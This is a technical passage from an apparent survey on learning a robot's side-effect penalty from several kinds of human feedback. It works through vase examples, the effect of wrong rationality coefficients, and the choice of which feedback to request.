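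### How β weights an answer

To see how, take the logarithm of the product and its derivative with respect to w. Let bᵢ be 1 if the option the owner chose breaks the vase and 0 if it doesn't, and let Bᵢ(w) be the probability of a breakage that the model predicts for that piece of feedback. The penalty enters the reward only as −w for a breakage, so the derivative is

Σ βᵢ·(Bᵢ(w) − bᵢ)

Each answer moves the estimate by β times the gap between what the model predicted and what the owner did. The value of β also affects Bᵢ, because a learner that assumes a careful owner predicts fewer breakages.

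Suppose the learner is considering w = 6 and the detour adds two steps. The owner has β = 1 in comparisons and β = 0.25 when steering. Her answers push the estimate by these amounts:

| Her choice | Comparison (β = 1) | Demonstration (β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | +0.018 | +0.067 |
| Shortcut through the vase | −0.982 | −0.183 |

A shortcut in a comparison lowers the estimate more than five times as much as one in a demonstration. But a detour in a demonstration raises it almost four times as much as one in a comparison, because the learner already predicted with near certainty that she would pick the detour when comparing.

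The advantage of a higher β therefore varies from answer to answer. How precisely an answer determines w depends on its Fisher information, β²·B·(1 − B). At d = 2 this is 0.018 for a comparison and 0.012 for a demonstration, so a comparison is worth 1.4 demonstrations. At d = 5 a comparison is worth 13, because the two paths are close in value and careless steering reveals little about which one she prefers.

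### One wrong coefficient in the mixture

Now suppose the owner, whose true penalty is 6, gives equal and unlimited numbers of comparisons and demonstrations at d = 2. She takes the detour in 98.2% of the comparisons and 73.1% of the demonstrations. The learner infers the penalty at which the derivative is zero:

| Assumed β: comparisons | Assumed β: demonstrations | Inferred penalty | Wrong decisions |
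|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 0.25 (true) | 6 | None |
| 1 | 1 | 3.79 | Breaks the vase when the detour adds 4 or 5 steps |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 9.15 | Walks 7, 8 or 9 extra steps |
| 0.25 | 1 | 3.57 | Breaks the vase when the detour adds 4 or 5 steps |

With β = 1 for both types, the learner infers the wrong penalty even though the coefficient is right for comparisons. It fits the overall detour rate of 85.7%, the average of the rates for the two types, which gives a penalty of 3.79. When a detour adds 4 steps, the robot therefore breaks the vase, with a regret of 2 each time.

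The learner is also much too confident. After 100 answers of each type, it estimates the penalty at 3.79 with a standard error of 0.2, so the true penalty is 11 standard errors away. A learner with the correct coefficients has a standard error of 0.58 using both types, compared with 0.75 using only the comparisons and 0.90 using only the demonstrations. The careless feedback makes the estimate more accurate, but only if the learner uses the correct coefficient for it.

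A single shared β of 0.45 would also give a penalty of 6, but only for this mixture of feedback. If the owner steers the robot nine times for every comparison, the same β gives a penalty of 4.5. Someone who tunes one β for all types of feedback would have to retune it whenever the proportions change.

Checking the learner's predictions separately for each type of feedback would reveal the problem in this example after a few dozen answers. A learner with a shared β predicts the same detour rate for both types, but the observed rates differ by 25 percentage points.

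### Why a weight on the loss is no substitute

Many methods train a reward model by summing a negative log-likelihood loss for each type of feedback. A designer who considers demonstrations unreliable can then multiply their loss by a number below 1. This reduces their influence but leaves the predictions unchanged, so the learner still models the owner as careful and treats her slips as evidence about the vase.

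If the vase learner assumes β = 1 for both types of feedback and multiplies the demonstration loss by 0.25, the inferred penalty rises from 3.79 to 4.6, but the robot still breaks the vase when the detour adds 5 steps. A weight of 0.05 raises the penalty to 5.5. The penalty reaches 6 only when the weight is zero, which discards the demonstrations.

The training procedure may also set the weight implicitly. Baur and colleagues describe a method by Mehta and Losey that learns from demonstrations, corrections and preferences on a robot arm. It uses the reward-rational framework of Jeon and colleagues but then adds the losses, so design choices such as sampling rates determine how much each type of feedback counts. Drawing four comparisons for every demonstration has the same effect as giving demonstrations a weight of 0.25.

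Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, raise another objection to that method. The method compares each demonstration only with slightly altered versions of the same path, so it loses the information that the demonstration is better than most other paths. This matters a great deal for side effects, because if the owner demonstrates a detour and every altered version also avoids the vase, w cancels and the demonstration contains no information about the penalty.

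### When every type becomes a constraint

Jeon and colleagues combined three types of feedback in one example, in which a robot arm had to balance efficient motion against its distance from a table and from a person. They used an infinite β for every type, so each piece of feedback became a hard constraint on the reward.

The learning process began with 1,371 candidate weightings of the three features. A designer's proxy reward gave good paths in two training scenes. Many other weightings also fitted this evidence, but some gave bad paths in two test scenes. An improved path from the person then ruled out weightings that gave up too much efficiency to stay close to the table. After one comparison, every remaining weighting gave the best path in all four scenes.

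The example shows how different types of feedback can fill each other's gaps, but not what happens when one of them contains a mistake. Hard constraints can then contradict each other, and with infinite coefficients the learner has no way to identify the unreliable type. Combining more types creates more chances for such a contradiction.

### When the answers are not independent

Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if the answers are independent given the reward, meaning that once the learner knows the penalty, one answer doesn't help it predict another. Jeon and colleagues consider this assumption natural when the robot controls which type of feedback it requests, since the person then thinks about only one type at a time. The assumption can still fail in several ways.

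People remember their answers and may repeat them to be consistent. Suppose an owner with w = 3 and β = 1 accidentally picks a four-step detour, then repeats that answer nine times from memory. One such answer favours a penalty of 6 over one of 3 by a factor of 3.3. If the learner multiplies the factors for all ten answers, it gets about 140,000, although she made only one decision. The learner should count repeated answers to the same question once, or leave enough time and variety between them for her to think again.

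Answers from the same day may also share a cause. If the owner is in a hurry, all her answers that day are noisier. The answers are then independent given both the penalty and that day's β, but not given the penalty alone, so a learner that uses her average β gives too much weight to her answers on days when she is hurried.

Finally, one piece of feedback can change the meaning of the next. In the corridor from the switch-off example, the goal is worth 8 and lies four steps away, the vase stands on the next step, and w is 0, 3, 6 or 9 with equal probability. The owner pushes the robot round the vase, which adds two steps, and then lets it finish without pressing the off button. With β = 1, the push raises the average penalty from 4.5 to 6.0. If the robot interprets the unpressed button as consent to its original plan, which led through the vase, the average falls to 3.1. But the owner was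 consenting to the corrected path, which avoids the vase. Carrying on along that path is worth 2 under every penalty, so her decision not to press the button gives no information about w, and the average should stay at 6.0.

### What the choice of feedback type reveals

Independence also fails when the owner can choose how to respond, since the type she picks is itself evidence about the penalty. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between types the meta-choice, and they model it as another noisy-rational choice:

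P(type i | w) = exp(β₀·Vᵢ(w)) / Σ exp(β₀·Vⱼ(w)), with the sum over all available types j

Vᵢ(w) is the average reward the person would get by using feedback type i, given the mistakes she makes within that type. The coefficient β₀ describes how well she chooses between types, and β₁, β₂ and so on describe how well she uses each one. The probability of a particular push is the probability that she chooses to push, multiplied by the probability of that push given that choice. If an act belongs to several types, as doing nothing does, its probability is the sum of these products over those types.

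In the corridor, suppose the owner can use the button (press it or do nothing) or a correction (push or do nothing), and every β is 1. If the corridor is wide, a push takes the robot round the vase and adds two steps. If it is narrow, the only possible push adds one step and still breaks the vase.

| What happens | Average penalty, ignoring the choice of type | Average penalty, including it |
|---|---|---|
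| Wide corridor, owner presses the button | 6.96 | 6.25 |
| Narrow corridor, owner presses the button | 6.96 | 7.31 |
| Wide corridor, owner pushes | 6.03 | 6.30 |

In the narrow corridor, the owner pressed the button because it was the only way to save the vase, which suggests that the vase is valuable. In the wide corridor, an owner who valued the vase would probably have pushed instead, so pressing the button is weaker evidence of its value.

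Jeon and colleagues tested this idea in the two lava layouts described earlier, one that favoured switching the robot off and one that favoured a correction. They compared a robot that used the meta-choice with a naive robot that considered only the feedback itself, and measured regret in environments that neither had seen. When the person chose the feedback type carefully (β₀ = 10), the robot that used the meta-choice could rule out more rewards. Its advantage in regret grew with β₀ and disappeared at β₀ = 0, where the choice of type is random.

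This is a best case, because the simulated person chose by the same formula that the robot used to interpret the choice, and the robot knew β₀. Real owners also prefer feedback that takes less effort. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the model could include effort. They expect it to matter especially when people choose between types of feedback, since people may avoid a difficult type unless it is very informative. Suppose the owner is across the room with the off button on her phone. She can't push the robot, so the correct average is 6.96, but a robot that assumes she could have pushed it gets 6.25 and undervalues the vase.

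The possible gain from modelling the owner's choice of feedback type is also smaller for a side-effect penalty than in the lava grid. Part of the gain there came from learning how much the goal mattered, which is information the vase robot already has. A designer who can't tell which responses were available to the owner therefore loses little by ignoring the choice of type.

### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

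The earliest combinations used two types of feedback, one after the other. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained a reward model for Atari games on demonstrations and then refined it with comparisons. Palan and colleagues (2019) did the same for motion planning, and Bıyık and colleagues (2022) followed the same order.

With exact Bayesian inference, the order of the demonstrations and comparisons wouldn't matter, because multiplying the prior by the two likelihoods gives the same posterior in either order. It matters for a neural network because later training can overwrite earlier learning. Brown and colleagues warn that the model may forget information that appears only in the demonstrations. For example, if the owner steers round a vase in one room and all the later comparisons come from rooms without one, the second stage has no data that would preserve the penalty. They also note that the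 two-stage scheme has no obvious place for other evidence, such as a ranking of the demonstrations or examples of what not to do.

### One reward and a likelihood for each type

MAVRL, a method by Baur and colleagues, trains on all types of feedback at once. It comes closest to the joint likelihood above for rewards that are too complex to list. A neural network takes a situation and an action and returns the mean and variance of a probability distribution over the reward. Training adds up the log-likelihoods of the comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, and a further term keeps the distribution close to a standard normal prior. Demonstrations and stops depend on the value of future behaviour, so a second network estimates that value, and another term keeps the two networks consistent.

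Baur and colleagues emphasise that this removes the need to choose weights between types of feedback. They argue that with one demonstration and 25 comparisons, any weights in a combined loss would be arbitrary, whereas likelihoods with known noise parameters determine the balance. The designer still has to supply those parameters, because the method doesn't fit β. The researchers set it to 5 for comparisons and to 10 for demonstrations in grid worlds, the same values they used to simulate the feedback. They mention that a learner could infer the noise parameters instead, but they don't test this.

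In three grid worlds, the simulated person gave 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, one demonstration and 256 stops. On the scale from the switch-off tests, where 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward, all four types together scored 100, 100 and 95, compared with 84, 95 and 78 for the best single type and 55, 94 and 47 for averaging separately trained reward models. In a spacecraft-landing game, demonstrations alone scored 116 and the full combination scored 94.

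The combination had more feedback than any single type, so Baur and colleagues repeated the test with a fixed total of 64 pieces in each grid world. All four types together then scored 62, 53 and 46 in the three worlds, while the best single type scored 62, 70 and 75. Demonstrations and ratings together did best in two of the worlds, with 99 and 88. Many of these averages have standard errors of about 10, but the results don't support the idea that more types are always better. The researchers used the score under the true reward to choose the split between types and the training settings, but a designer who is still learning the reward can't measure that score.

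The experiment most relevant to β gave the learner false noise parameters. With correct parameters, the full combination scored 100 and 95 in the two grid worlds that contain dangerous squares, a cliff in one and traps in the other.

| What the learner gets wrong | Cliff: that type alone | Cliff: all four types | Traps: that type alone | Traps: all four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons: assumes β = 5, true value 0.01 | 47 | 90 | 43 | 92 |
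| Demonstrations: assumes β = 10, true value 0.1 | 15 | 38 | 43 | 73 |
| Ratings: ignores added noise | 30 | 100 | 36 | 100 |
| Stops: expects them far more readily than they come | 29 | 100 | 46 | 100 |
| All four at once | – | 43 | – | 54 |

The other types of feedback made up for almost any single error, but not the one about demonstrations. In the cliff world, a single careless demonstration among 385 pieces of feedback reduced the score from 100 to 38. Baur and colleagues call demonstrations the structural weak point of the method.

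The coefficients offer a possible explanation. The simulated person compares average reward per step over segments of 10 steps, so a β of 5 amounts to 0.5 on the total reward. The β of 10 for demonstrations applies to the value of each action, which includes the reward from later steps. Per unit of reward, a mistake in a demonstration therefore counts about 20 times as much as one in a comparison. If the true β for demonstrations is 0.1, they contain a mistake at almost every step. A lower assumed β for demonstrations would probably have limited the damage, but the researchers tested only learners that overestimated how careful people are. They also didn't compare separate coefficients with a shared one.

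### Averaging separate reward models

Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of six types of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a score for a group of similar situations and actions) and comparisons between such descriptions. They used 10,000 pieces of simulated feedback for each type. An agent then learned from either the average of the six models' predictions or a weighted average that gave less weight to models with more uncertain predictions.

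In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the average matched the best single type and clearly beat the typical type. In Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than the typical type, and sometimes did worse. Metz and colleagues report preliminary evidence that using only some of the types works better than using all six, and they suspect the uncertainty estimates are poorly calibrated.

Weighting estimates by their uncertainty can make the combined penalty less accurate, as the vase case shows. With β = 1 assumed for both types, the comparisons alone imply a penalty of 6 and the demonstrations alone imply 3, so a plain average gives 4.5. After 100 answers of each type, the learner's standard errors are 0.75 for the comparisons and 0.23 for the demonstrations. The error for the demonstrations is small because a learner that assumes a careful owner treats her mixture of detours and shortcuts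 as precise evidence of a low penalty. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its standard error gives 3.7, which is further from the truth than the plain average.

Separately trained models may also use different scales. Baur and colleagues blame such differences for the poor results of averaging in their tests. A fixed task reward would remove this problem, because every model would have to measure the penalty in steps.

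Metz and colleagues also found that noise affects the types of feedback differently. As they increased the noise, models trained on ratings and comparisons agreed less and less with the true reward, while those trained on descriptions were more stable. Their noise experiments also use the letter β, but for the amount of noise, so larger values mean more mistakes.

### Ranking paths instead of choosing one

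Brown and colleagues address a practical difficulty with the joint likelihood, which is that a demonstration is a choice among all possible paths and nobody can list them. Their method, LEOPARD, uses only paths that the robot has already taken or that a person has shown it. It turns feedback into rankings, some of which cover only part of the paths. For ranking j, each path τ contributes the factor

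exp(βⱼ·R(τ)) / (exp(βⱼ·R(τ)) + Σ exp(βⱼ·R(τ′)))

where the sum runs over all the paths τ′ that ranking j places below τ. A comparison is a ranking of two paths and gives the Bradley–Terry formula. Good demonstrations rank above everything the robot has done, and examples of bad behaviour rank below it. Each ranking has its own β, and Brown and colleagues recommend equal values for feedback of the same type from the same source.

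This makes it easy to use negative examples, such as a recording in which the vase breaks. The factors also ensure that every demonstration counts. Suppose the owner demonstrates a two-step and a four-step detour. A simpler model might require only that at least one of them beats the robot's shortcut. At w = 3.5 and β = 1, the probability of this is 0.84 because the two-step detour is better than the shortcut, even though the four-step detour is worse. The ranking adds a factor of 0.38 for the four-step detour, which favours penalties above 4.

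A weakness is that the strength of the evidence from a demonstration depends on what the robot has already done. If the robot has taken the shortcut once, a demonstrated detour of two steps (β = 0.25) favours a penalty of 6 for breaking the vase over a penalty of 0 by a factor of 1.9. If it has taken the same shortcut ten times, the factor is 3.7, although the owner's demonstration is the same.

Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks with 16 random seeds each. With comparisons and good demonstrations, it beat both the two-stage approach and another combined method on every task. In HalfCheetah it earned a true reward of 5,650, against 1,540 for the best version of the two-stage approach. The advantage of mixing feedback types was less clear, since good demonstrations alone did best on two of the four tasks. In Cliff Walking, an agent has to reach a goal without stepping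 off a cliff. The researchers write that the full mixture did best on this task, but in their table of final scores it has 514, while good and bad demonstrations without comparisons have 883.

The Cliff Walking scores leave out runs in which the agent kept falling. The researchers excluded as outliers all runs with a reward below −3,000 on any iteration after the first, including 2 of LEOPARD's 16 runs with comparisons and good demonstrations. These excluded runs are the most important ones for studying side effects.

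### Who gave the feedback, and what could go wrong

In all of these experiments the feedback was simulated, and the harms were mostly incidental:

| Work | Source of the feedback | Harm in the test | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues, robot arm | Worked example | Moving too close to a person | Infinite |
| Jeon and colleagues, lava grid | Simulation | Entering lava | Set by the researchers |
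| Baur and colleagues | Simulation | Cliffs and traps | Set by the researchers |
| Metz and colleagues | Simulation | Not measured separately | Infinite, with noise added later |
| Brown and colleagues | Simulation | Falling off a cliff | One per ranking |

In the user study by Ghosal and colleagues, real people gave two types of feedback, but the reward was based on coloured tiles and the task had no separate side effect.

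None of the combination experiments kept a known task reward and learned only a penalty, so their results on wrong rationality coefficients (β) may not fully apply to that setting. A learner that infers the whole reward can rescale it to correct for an error shared by every β, but not for errors that differ between types of feedback. A learner with a fixed task reward can't correct for either, so it depends even more on having the right β for each type.

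## Deciding which type of feedback to ask for

A robot that can learn from several types of feedback has to decide which type to request next, and about which paths. It should ask a question whose answer it can't predict but the owner can give reliably. Both conditions depend on β, so a wrong value of β can make the robot ask poor questions as well as misread the answers.

### Expected information gain

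The usual score for a question is its expected information gain: how much the answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty about the penalty, averaged over the possible answers. The unit is the bit, which is what one learns by finding out which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Ghosal and colleagues start from the average KL divergence between the posterior and the prior. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of posterior to prior equals P(c | w, x) / P(c | x), so the gain from a query x is

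gain(x) = Σ P(w) Σ P(c | w, x)·log₂(P(c | w, x) / P(c | x))

The outer sum runs over the candidate penalties and the inner one over the possible answers. P(c | x) is the robot's forecast of the answer, averaged over the penalties, so the robot needs only its prior and the choice model for that type of feedback. Comparisons and switch-offs have few possible answers, so the robot can compute the sum exactly. There are too many possible demonstrations to do this, so Ghosal and colleagues sample a few for each candidate reward and starting point.

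Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, write the same quantity as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty when answering. Suppose the three candidate penalties 0, 6 and 12 are equally likely, and the owner has β = 1. If the robot asks her to compare the shortcut with a three-step detour, she picks the detour with probability 0.047, 0.953 or 0.9999, respectively. The robot therefore assigns the detour a probability of two thirds, so its uncertainty is 0.92 bits. Her own uncertainty averages 0.18 bits, so the gain is 0.73 bits.

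| Extra steps in the detour | Gain at β = 1 (bits) | Gain at β = 0.25 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.19 |

The best question depends on β. If the owner is careful (high β), the robot should not ask about the six-step detour, because an owner whose penalty is 6 would answer at random. If the owner is careless (low β), every answer is noisy, and the six-step question works best because it separates the penalties 0 and 12 most widely. An owner with penalty 0 would choose the detour 18% of the time, and an owner with penalty 12 would choose it 82% of the time.

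Bıyık and colleagues prefer information gain to an older method called volume removal, which in effect looks for questions whose answers the robot is least able to predict. They prove that a pair of identical recordings is an optimal question under volume removal, because the person would choose between them at random. In the vase case, volume removal rates two copies of the same recording as highly as the six-step question, although the copies have an information gain of 0 bits and the six-step question has 0.65 bits.

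### The cost of the owner's time

Ghosal and colleagues leave the person's time and effort out of the calculation and list them as future work. Jeon and colleagues remark that such costs are easy to add. Bıyık and colleagues do so by subtracting a cost from the gain:

value(x) = gain(x) − cost(x)

The cost can depend on how long the answer takes or how many similar questions the person has already answered. They prove that the robot should stop asking if and only if the best remaining question has a negative value.

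Suppose each comparison carries a penalty of 0.2 bits. The three-step question is then worth 0.53 bits, so the robot asks it, and the owner picks the detour. Next it asks about a nine-step detour, and she picks the shortcut. The probability that w = 6 is now 0.91. The best remaining question would provide only 0.18 bits, less than the penalty, so the robot stops asking.

To use this rule, somebody has to choose how many bits are worth a minute. Bits also don't measure how much an answer is worth to the owner. The questions about three and nine steps both provide 0.73 bits. Suppose that every detour in her house adds two steps. After either answer to the nine-step question, the average penalty is still above 2, so the robot will take the detours. A "shortcut" answer to the three-step question would lower the average to 0.3 and change what the robot does. Asking the three-step question therefore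 raises the expected reward by 0.57 for every later corridor, while asking the nine-step question doesn't raise it at all. A designer who knows which detours the robot will meet can score questions by expected reward instead.

### When a demonstration beats a comparison

Two experiments seem to disagree about which type of feedback to request. Jeon and colleagues tested the choice between demonstrations and comparisons in eight grid worlds of 25 by 25 squares, four for learning and four for testing. The reward was a weighted sum of each square's red, green and blue values. The robot made ten requests, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 true rewards. Demonstrations were best at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. Using both gave lower regret than demonstrations alone and needed fewer requests than comparisons alone.

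Ghosal and colleagues computed the information gain of the most informative query of each type, assuming that a person's rationality, β, was the same for every type. Demonstrations were the most informative when β was high, but comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was low. The second result is surprising at first, because a demonstrator chooses from many more paths than a person making a comparison.

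A room with two vases shows how this happens. The straight route breaks both vases. A middle route adds 3 steps and breaks one, and a long route adds 12 steps and breaks none. Relative to a clear straight path, these routes are worth −2w, −3 − w and −12. The straight route is therefore best if w = 0, the middle one if w = 6 and the long one if w = 12. The robot can ask the owner to demonstrate a route or to compare any two of them:

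| β, the same for both types | Demonstration (bits) | Best comparison (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Infinite | 1.58 | 0.92 |

A perfectly careful owner reveals the penalty with a single demonstration, while a comparison gives at most one bit. But an owner with β = 0.25 takes the middle route 31% of the time if w = 0, 51% if w = 6 and 31% if w = 12, so the robot learns little from seeing it. A comparison between the straight route and the long one removes that option. Comparisons are more informative below a β of about 0.44, and demonstrations are more informative above it. Even above that value, a comparison can be the better request if a demonstration costs enough more. At β = 1, the difference must be at least 0.5 bits.

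Ghosal and colleagues explain the crossover with a more abstract example. The reward depends on one of N directions and can be positive or negative, so there are 2N candidate rewards. Each direction has two extreme options and 2K conservative ones. If the reward depends on that direction, one extreme option is worth R₁ and the other −R₁, depending on the reward's sign, and each conservative option is worth R₂ or −R₂. If the reward depends on a different direction, all of these options are worth R₃, where R₁ > R₂ > R₃ > 0. A demonstrator can choose any option, and a comparison offers the two extreme options of one direction.

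When β is low, the demonstrator often picks a conservative option or one from an irrelevant direction, and neither changes the posterior much. This happens more often as K grows. A comparison excludes the conservative options, but the robot has to guess the direction and is right only one time in N. Suppose N = 4, K = 4, R₁ = 4, R₂ = 1 and R₃ = 0.5. A demonstration from a perfectly rational demonstrator then identifies one of eight candidates and so gives 3 bits, while a comparison gives 0.25 bits on average. As β approaches 0, the comparison becomes almost four times as informative as the demonstration. Ghosal and colleagues note that comparisons are better at every β if there is only one direction.

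The example considers only one kind of comparison, so it gives a lower bound on what the best comparison could achieve. The chosen size of the example also affects the result. With many directions and few conservative options, demonstrations remain better than comparisons down to lower values of β.

### How the two findings fit together

The experiment by Jeon and colleagues treated every answer as error-free, which is equivalent to an infinite β. Ghosal and colleagues also find demonstrations more informative when β is very high, so the early part of Jeon and colleagues' result agrees with theirs. The experiment provides little evidence about a person who steers badly.

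Comparisons become more useful than demonstrations later on because further demonstrations stop adding information. Suppose the penalty w can be any number from 0 to 12, and a perfectly careful owner demonstrates the middle route in the room with two vases. The robot concludes that w is between 3 and 9. The middle route is best for all of these values, so a second demonstration would be identical. But if she compares the straight route with the long one, neither of which she would choose herself, her answer shows whether w is above or below 6.

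The exact point at which Jeon and colleagues' robot switched feedback types depends on how they scored the requests. In this experiment they counted the candidate rewards that would remain after the answer, instead of using information gain. They used the expected number for demonstrations and the worst-case number for comparisons. If three penalties are equally likely and a comparison separates one from the other two, the expected number is 1.67 and the worst case is 2. The scoring therefore somewhat favoured demonstrations.

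Bıyık and colleagues prove that asking questions after the demonstrations yields at least as much information as asking them before. They argue that a demonstration provides the same information at any time, but the robot can choose more informative questions once it has seen one. Their result applies to demonstrations that the robot receives passively. If the robot picks the starting point of each demonstration, as in the other two studies, it can choose both starting points and questions better later on.

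The proof is also complete only for a single question. For a series, it assumes that choosing the best next question each time produces the best series, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that information gain has no such guarantee. Finally, the theorem compares two orders for the same demonstrations but doesn't show that they are worth requesting. With an owner who steers at β = 0.1 but compares at β = 1, the robot in the room with two vases would gain 0.09 bits from a demonstration and 0.73 from a comparison, so starting with demonstrations would waste her time.

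### Choosing questions and interpreting answers

A learner uses β both to choose a query and to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues separated these uses by simulating four robots, one for each combination of true or default β in the two uses.

| True β: demonstrations | True β: comparisons | True β: stops | Default β | Use for which the true β mattered more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | Choosing queries |
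| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 | Interpreting answers |

The room with two vases shows why, if we leave out the stops. In the first case, a robot that assumes β = 1 for both types expects 1.23 bits from a demonstration and 0.73 from a comparison, so it asks for demonstrations. But at their true β of 0.1, demonstrations give only 0.09 bits each, while a comparison at its true β of 10 would give 0.92. A robot that chooses correctly asks for comparisons, and interpreting them with the default β = 1 does little damage. If the owner prefers the middle route to the straight one, the robot assigns a 2% probability to a worthless vase, when it should be practically 0.

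In the second case, the robot asks for a demonstration whether it uses the default β of 10 or the true values. With the default, it expects 1.58 bits from a demonstration and 0.92 from a comparison; with the true values, it expects 1.23 and 0.65. The default does harm when the robot interprets the demonstration. An owner with w = 6 and β = 1 takes the wrong, straight route in about one demonstration out of 11. If she does, a robot that assumes β = 10 gives the true penalty a probability of about one in ten trillion, compared with 5% under the correct β.

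Ghosal and colleagues also tried a third case, in which the default β was too high for every feedback type but comparisons were the most informative. Using the true β to choose queries was very important here, and using the default to interpret the answers did more harm than in the first case. Both results are what one would expect if the two kinds of damage occur together.

Each ablation covers one combination of values, and the simulated people follow the noisy-rational model exactly, so the results don't show which kind of damage is more common. They do suggest computing the best query for each plausible set of coefficients. If the best query is always the same, a better estimate of β will improve only the interpretation of the response. The user study described earlier is consistent with β affecting both the choice of query and the interpretation, since fitted coefficients helped most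 when the robot also chose the type of feedback.

### Adaptive feedback selection

Anand and Saisubramanian's method, adaptive feedback selection, does not use β. It learns a side-effect penalty directly and keeps the task reward fixed. The robot initially assumes that none of its actions cause harm. In each round, it picks a set of situations, called critical states, and one feedback format, then asks about all of those states in that format.

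There are seven formats:

- **Approval.** The person approves or disapproves of randomly chosen actions.
- **Annotated approval.** The person also says how severe the harm of each disapproved action is.
- **Corrections.** The person watches the robot follow its usual behaviour and replaces any unacceptable action. If every action does harm, the person picks the least harmful one.
- **Annotated corrections.** The person also rates the severity of the action that they replaced.
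- **Rank.** The person picks the safer of two actions.
- **Demo-action mismatch.** The person demonstrates a safe action in each state, and the robot compares it with its own choice.
- **Gaze.** The robot checks whether the outcome of an action lies where the person was looking.

The robot translates every answer into a label of no harm, mild harm or severe harm. It labels an unacceptable action as severe harm unless the person has said otherwise. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then learns to predict the label from features of the situation, such as whether there is a vase or a carpet, so the robot can extend a few answers to rooms it hasn't asked about. The robot converts the predicted labels into penalties of 0, 5 and 10 and plans with the sum of task cost and penalty.

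This translation creates errors even when the person makes none. In the rank format, a person who sees two safe actions picks one at random, and the robot marks the other as unacceptable. After a correction, the robot treats every action except the person's correction as unacceptable, although there may have been two ways round the vase.

The designer, not the person giving feedback, sets the penalties by fixing the exchange rate between vases and steps in advance. The feedback only sorts actions into categories. Suppose a vase is worth 6 steps to its owner, and she calls the shortcut unacceptable without rating it. The robot gives it a penalty of 10 and will walk 7, 8 or 9 extra steps to spare the vase, no matter how many more answers she gives.

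### Picking the critical states

To find the critical states, the robot first groups similar situations into clusters. In the vase domain, the three clusters are no vase, a vase on carpet and a vase on a hard floor. All clusters start with equal weight. After that, a cluster's weight is proportional to the average divergence D_KL(pᵗ ‖ qᵗ⁻¹) over the states in it that the robot last asked about, where pᵗ is the labels collected up to round t and qᵗ⁻¹ is the classifier's predictions before the latest answers. The divergence is large where the classifier was wrong.

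Suppose the divergences for the three clusters are 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and the robot can ask about ten states. The weights are then 0, ⅓ and ⅔. The robot rounds down but takes at least one state from each cluster, which gives 1, 3 and 6 states. The minimum of one state keeps the robot checking clusters it seems to understand. Any states left over from rounding go to the cluster with the highest weight.

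### Picking the format

The robot then chooses the format f with the highest value of

ψ(f) / (V_f·C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε))

ψ(f) is the probability that the person will respond in this format (it has nothing to do with the grounding function). C(f) is the cost of a response in time or effort, n_f is the number of times that the robot has received this format, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The square root is a bonus for formats that the robot has rarely used, and it grows slowly with the number of rounds t. Designers have to supply ψ and C beforehand, from expert judgement or earlier interactions with the person.

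V_f measures the mismatch that remains after learning, although Anand and Saisubramanian call it the information gain of the format. It is the average of D_KL(pᵗ ‖ qᵗ) over the critical states, where qᵗ is the classifier after retraining on the new answers. A small V_f means that the robot has learned what the person told it, so dividing by V_f favours formats that the robot learns from well. The name is confusing because dividing by a gain would favour the least useful format.

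For example, suppose corrections have V = 0.1, ψ = 0.5, C = 2 and three uses, and approvals have V = 0.5, ψ = 0.9, C = 1 and six uses. In round 10, corrections score 2.5 + 0.9 = 3.4 and approvals score 1.8 + 0.6 = 2.4, so the robot asks for corrections. If C for corrections doubles to 4, their score falls to 2.1 and the robot asks for approvals.

The formula still has two problems. Every V_f starts at 0, so the first term is undefined until the robot has used a format once. An implementation therefore has to add a small constant or try every format first. A low V_f can also mean there was nothing to learn. If the owner approves of ten actions in a room without a vase, the classifier predicts all ten labels correctly, V_f is close to 0, and approvals get a very high score. Choosing states where the classifier was wrong makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The fall in the mismatch,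 D_KL(pᵗ ‖ qᵗ⁻¹) − D_KL(pᵗ ‖ qᵗ), would measure progress more directly and belongs in the numerator.

Even then, the score would measure how useful a format has been, whereas expected information gain predicts the effect of the next answer. The advantage of the score is that the robot doesn't need a choice model. A robot that has one can account for the probability and cost of a response by maximising ψ(f)·gain/C(f).

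### Results against a method that models β

Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulated domains. In the city domain, a robot can damage grass, which is a mild harm, and the damage is more severe where there are puddles. The vase domain has the two kinds of floor described earlier. In a box-pushing task, a robot harms a hazard zone by pushing a box across it, but can avoid this by wrapping the box for one extra unit of cost. In the Atari game Freeway, a chicken crosses a road, and being hit by a car is a severe harm that also sets it back. Some harm was unavoidable in the city and vase domains.

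One of the baselines was the method of Ghosal and colleagues, which fits β and picks the format with the highest information gain. Adaptive selection kept the average penalty similar to or lower than all the baselines that had to learn. The average cost of completing the task was as follows:

| Domain | No learning | Fitted β | Adaptive selection | Full knowledge of the harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
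| City | 36.1 | 40.1 | 49.2 | 51.4 |
| Vase | 36.0 | 37.4 | 63.0 | 54.5 |
| Box pushing | 39.8 | 42.2 | 46.2 | 44.6 |
| Freeway | 61,661 | 71,717 | 1,727 | 3,760 |

Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that adaptive selection doesn't substantially affect task performance. In the vase domain, however, it raised the cost by 75% compared with a robot that ignored the vases. Part of this increase is necessary, since a robot with full knowledge of the harms also had a cost of 54.5. The cost of adaptive selection was 8.5 higher than that, which could be because its penalty is too high, or could be chance, since the standard error of the full-knowledge result is 6.7. In Freeway, avoiding harm and finishing the task go together, and adaptive selection had a far lower cost than no learning.

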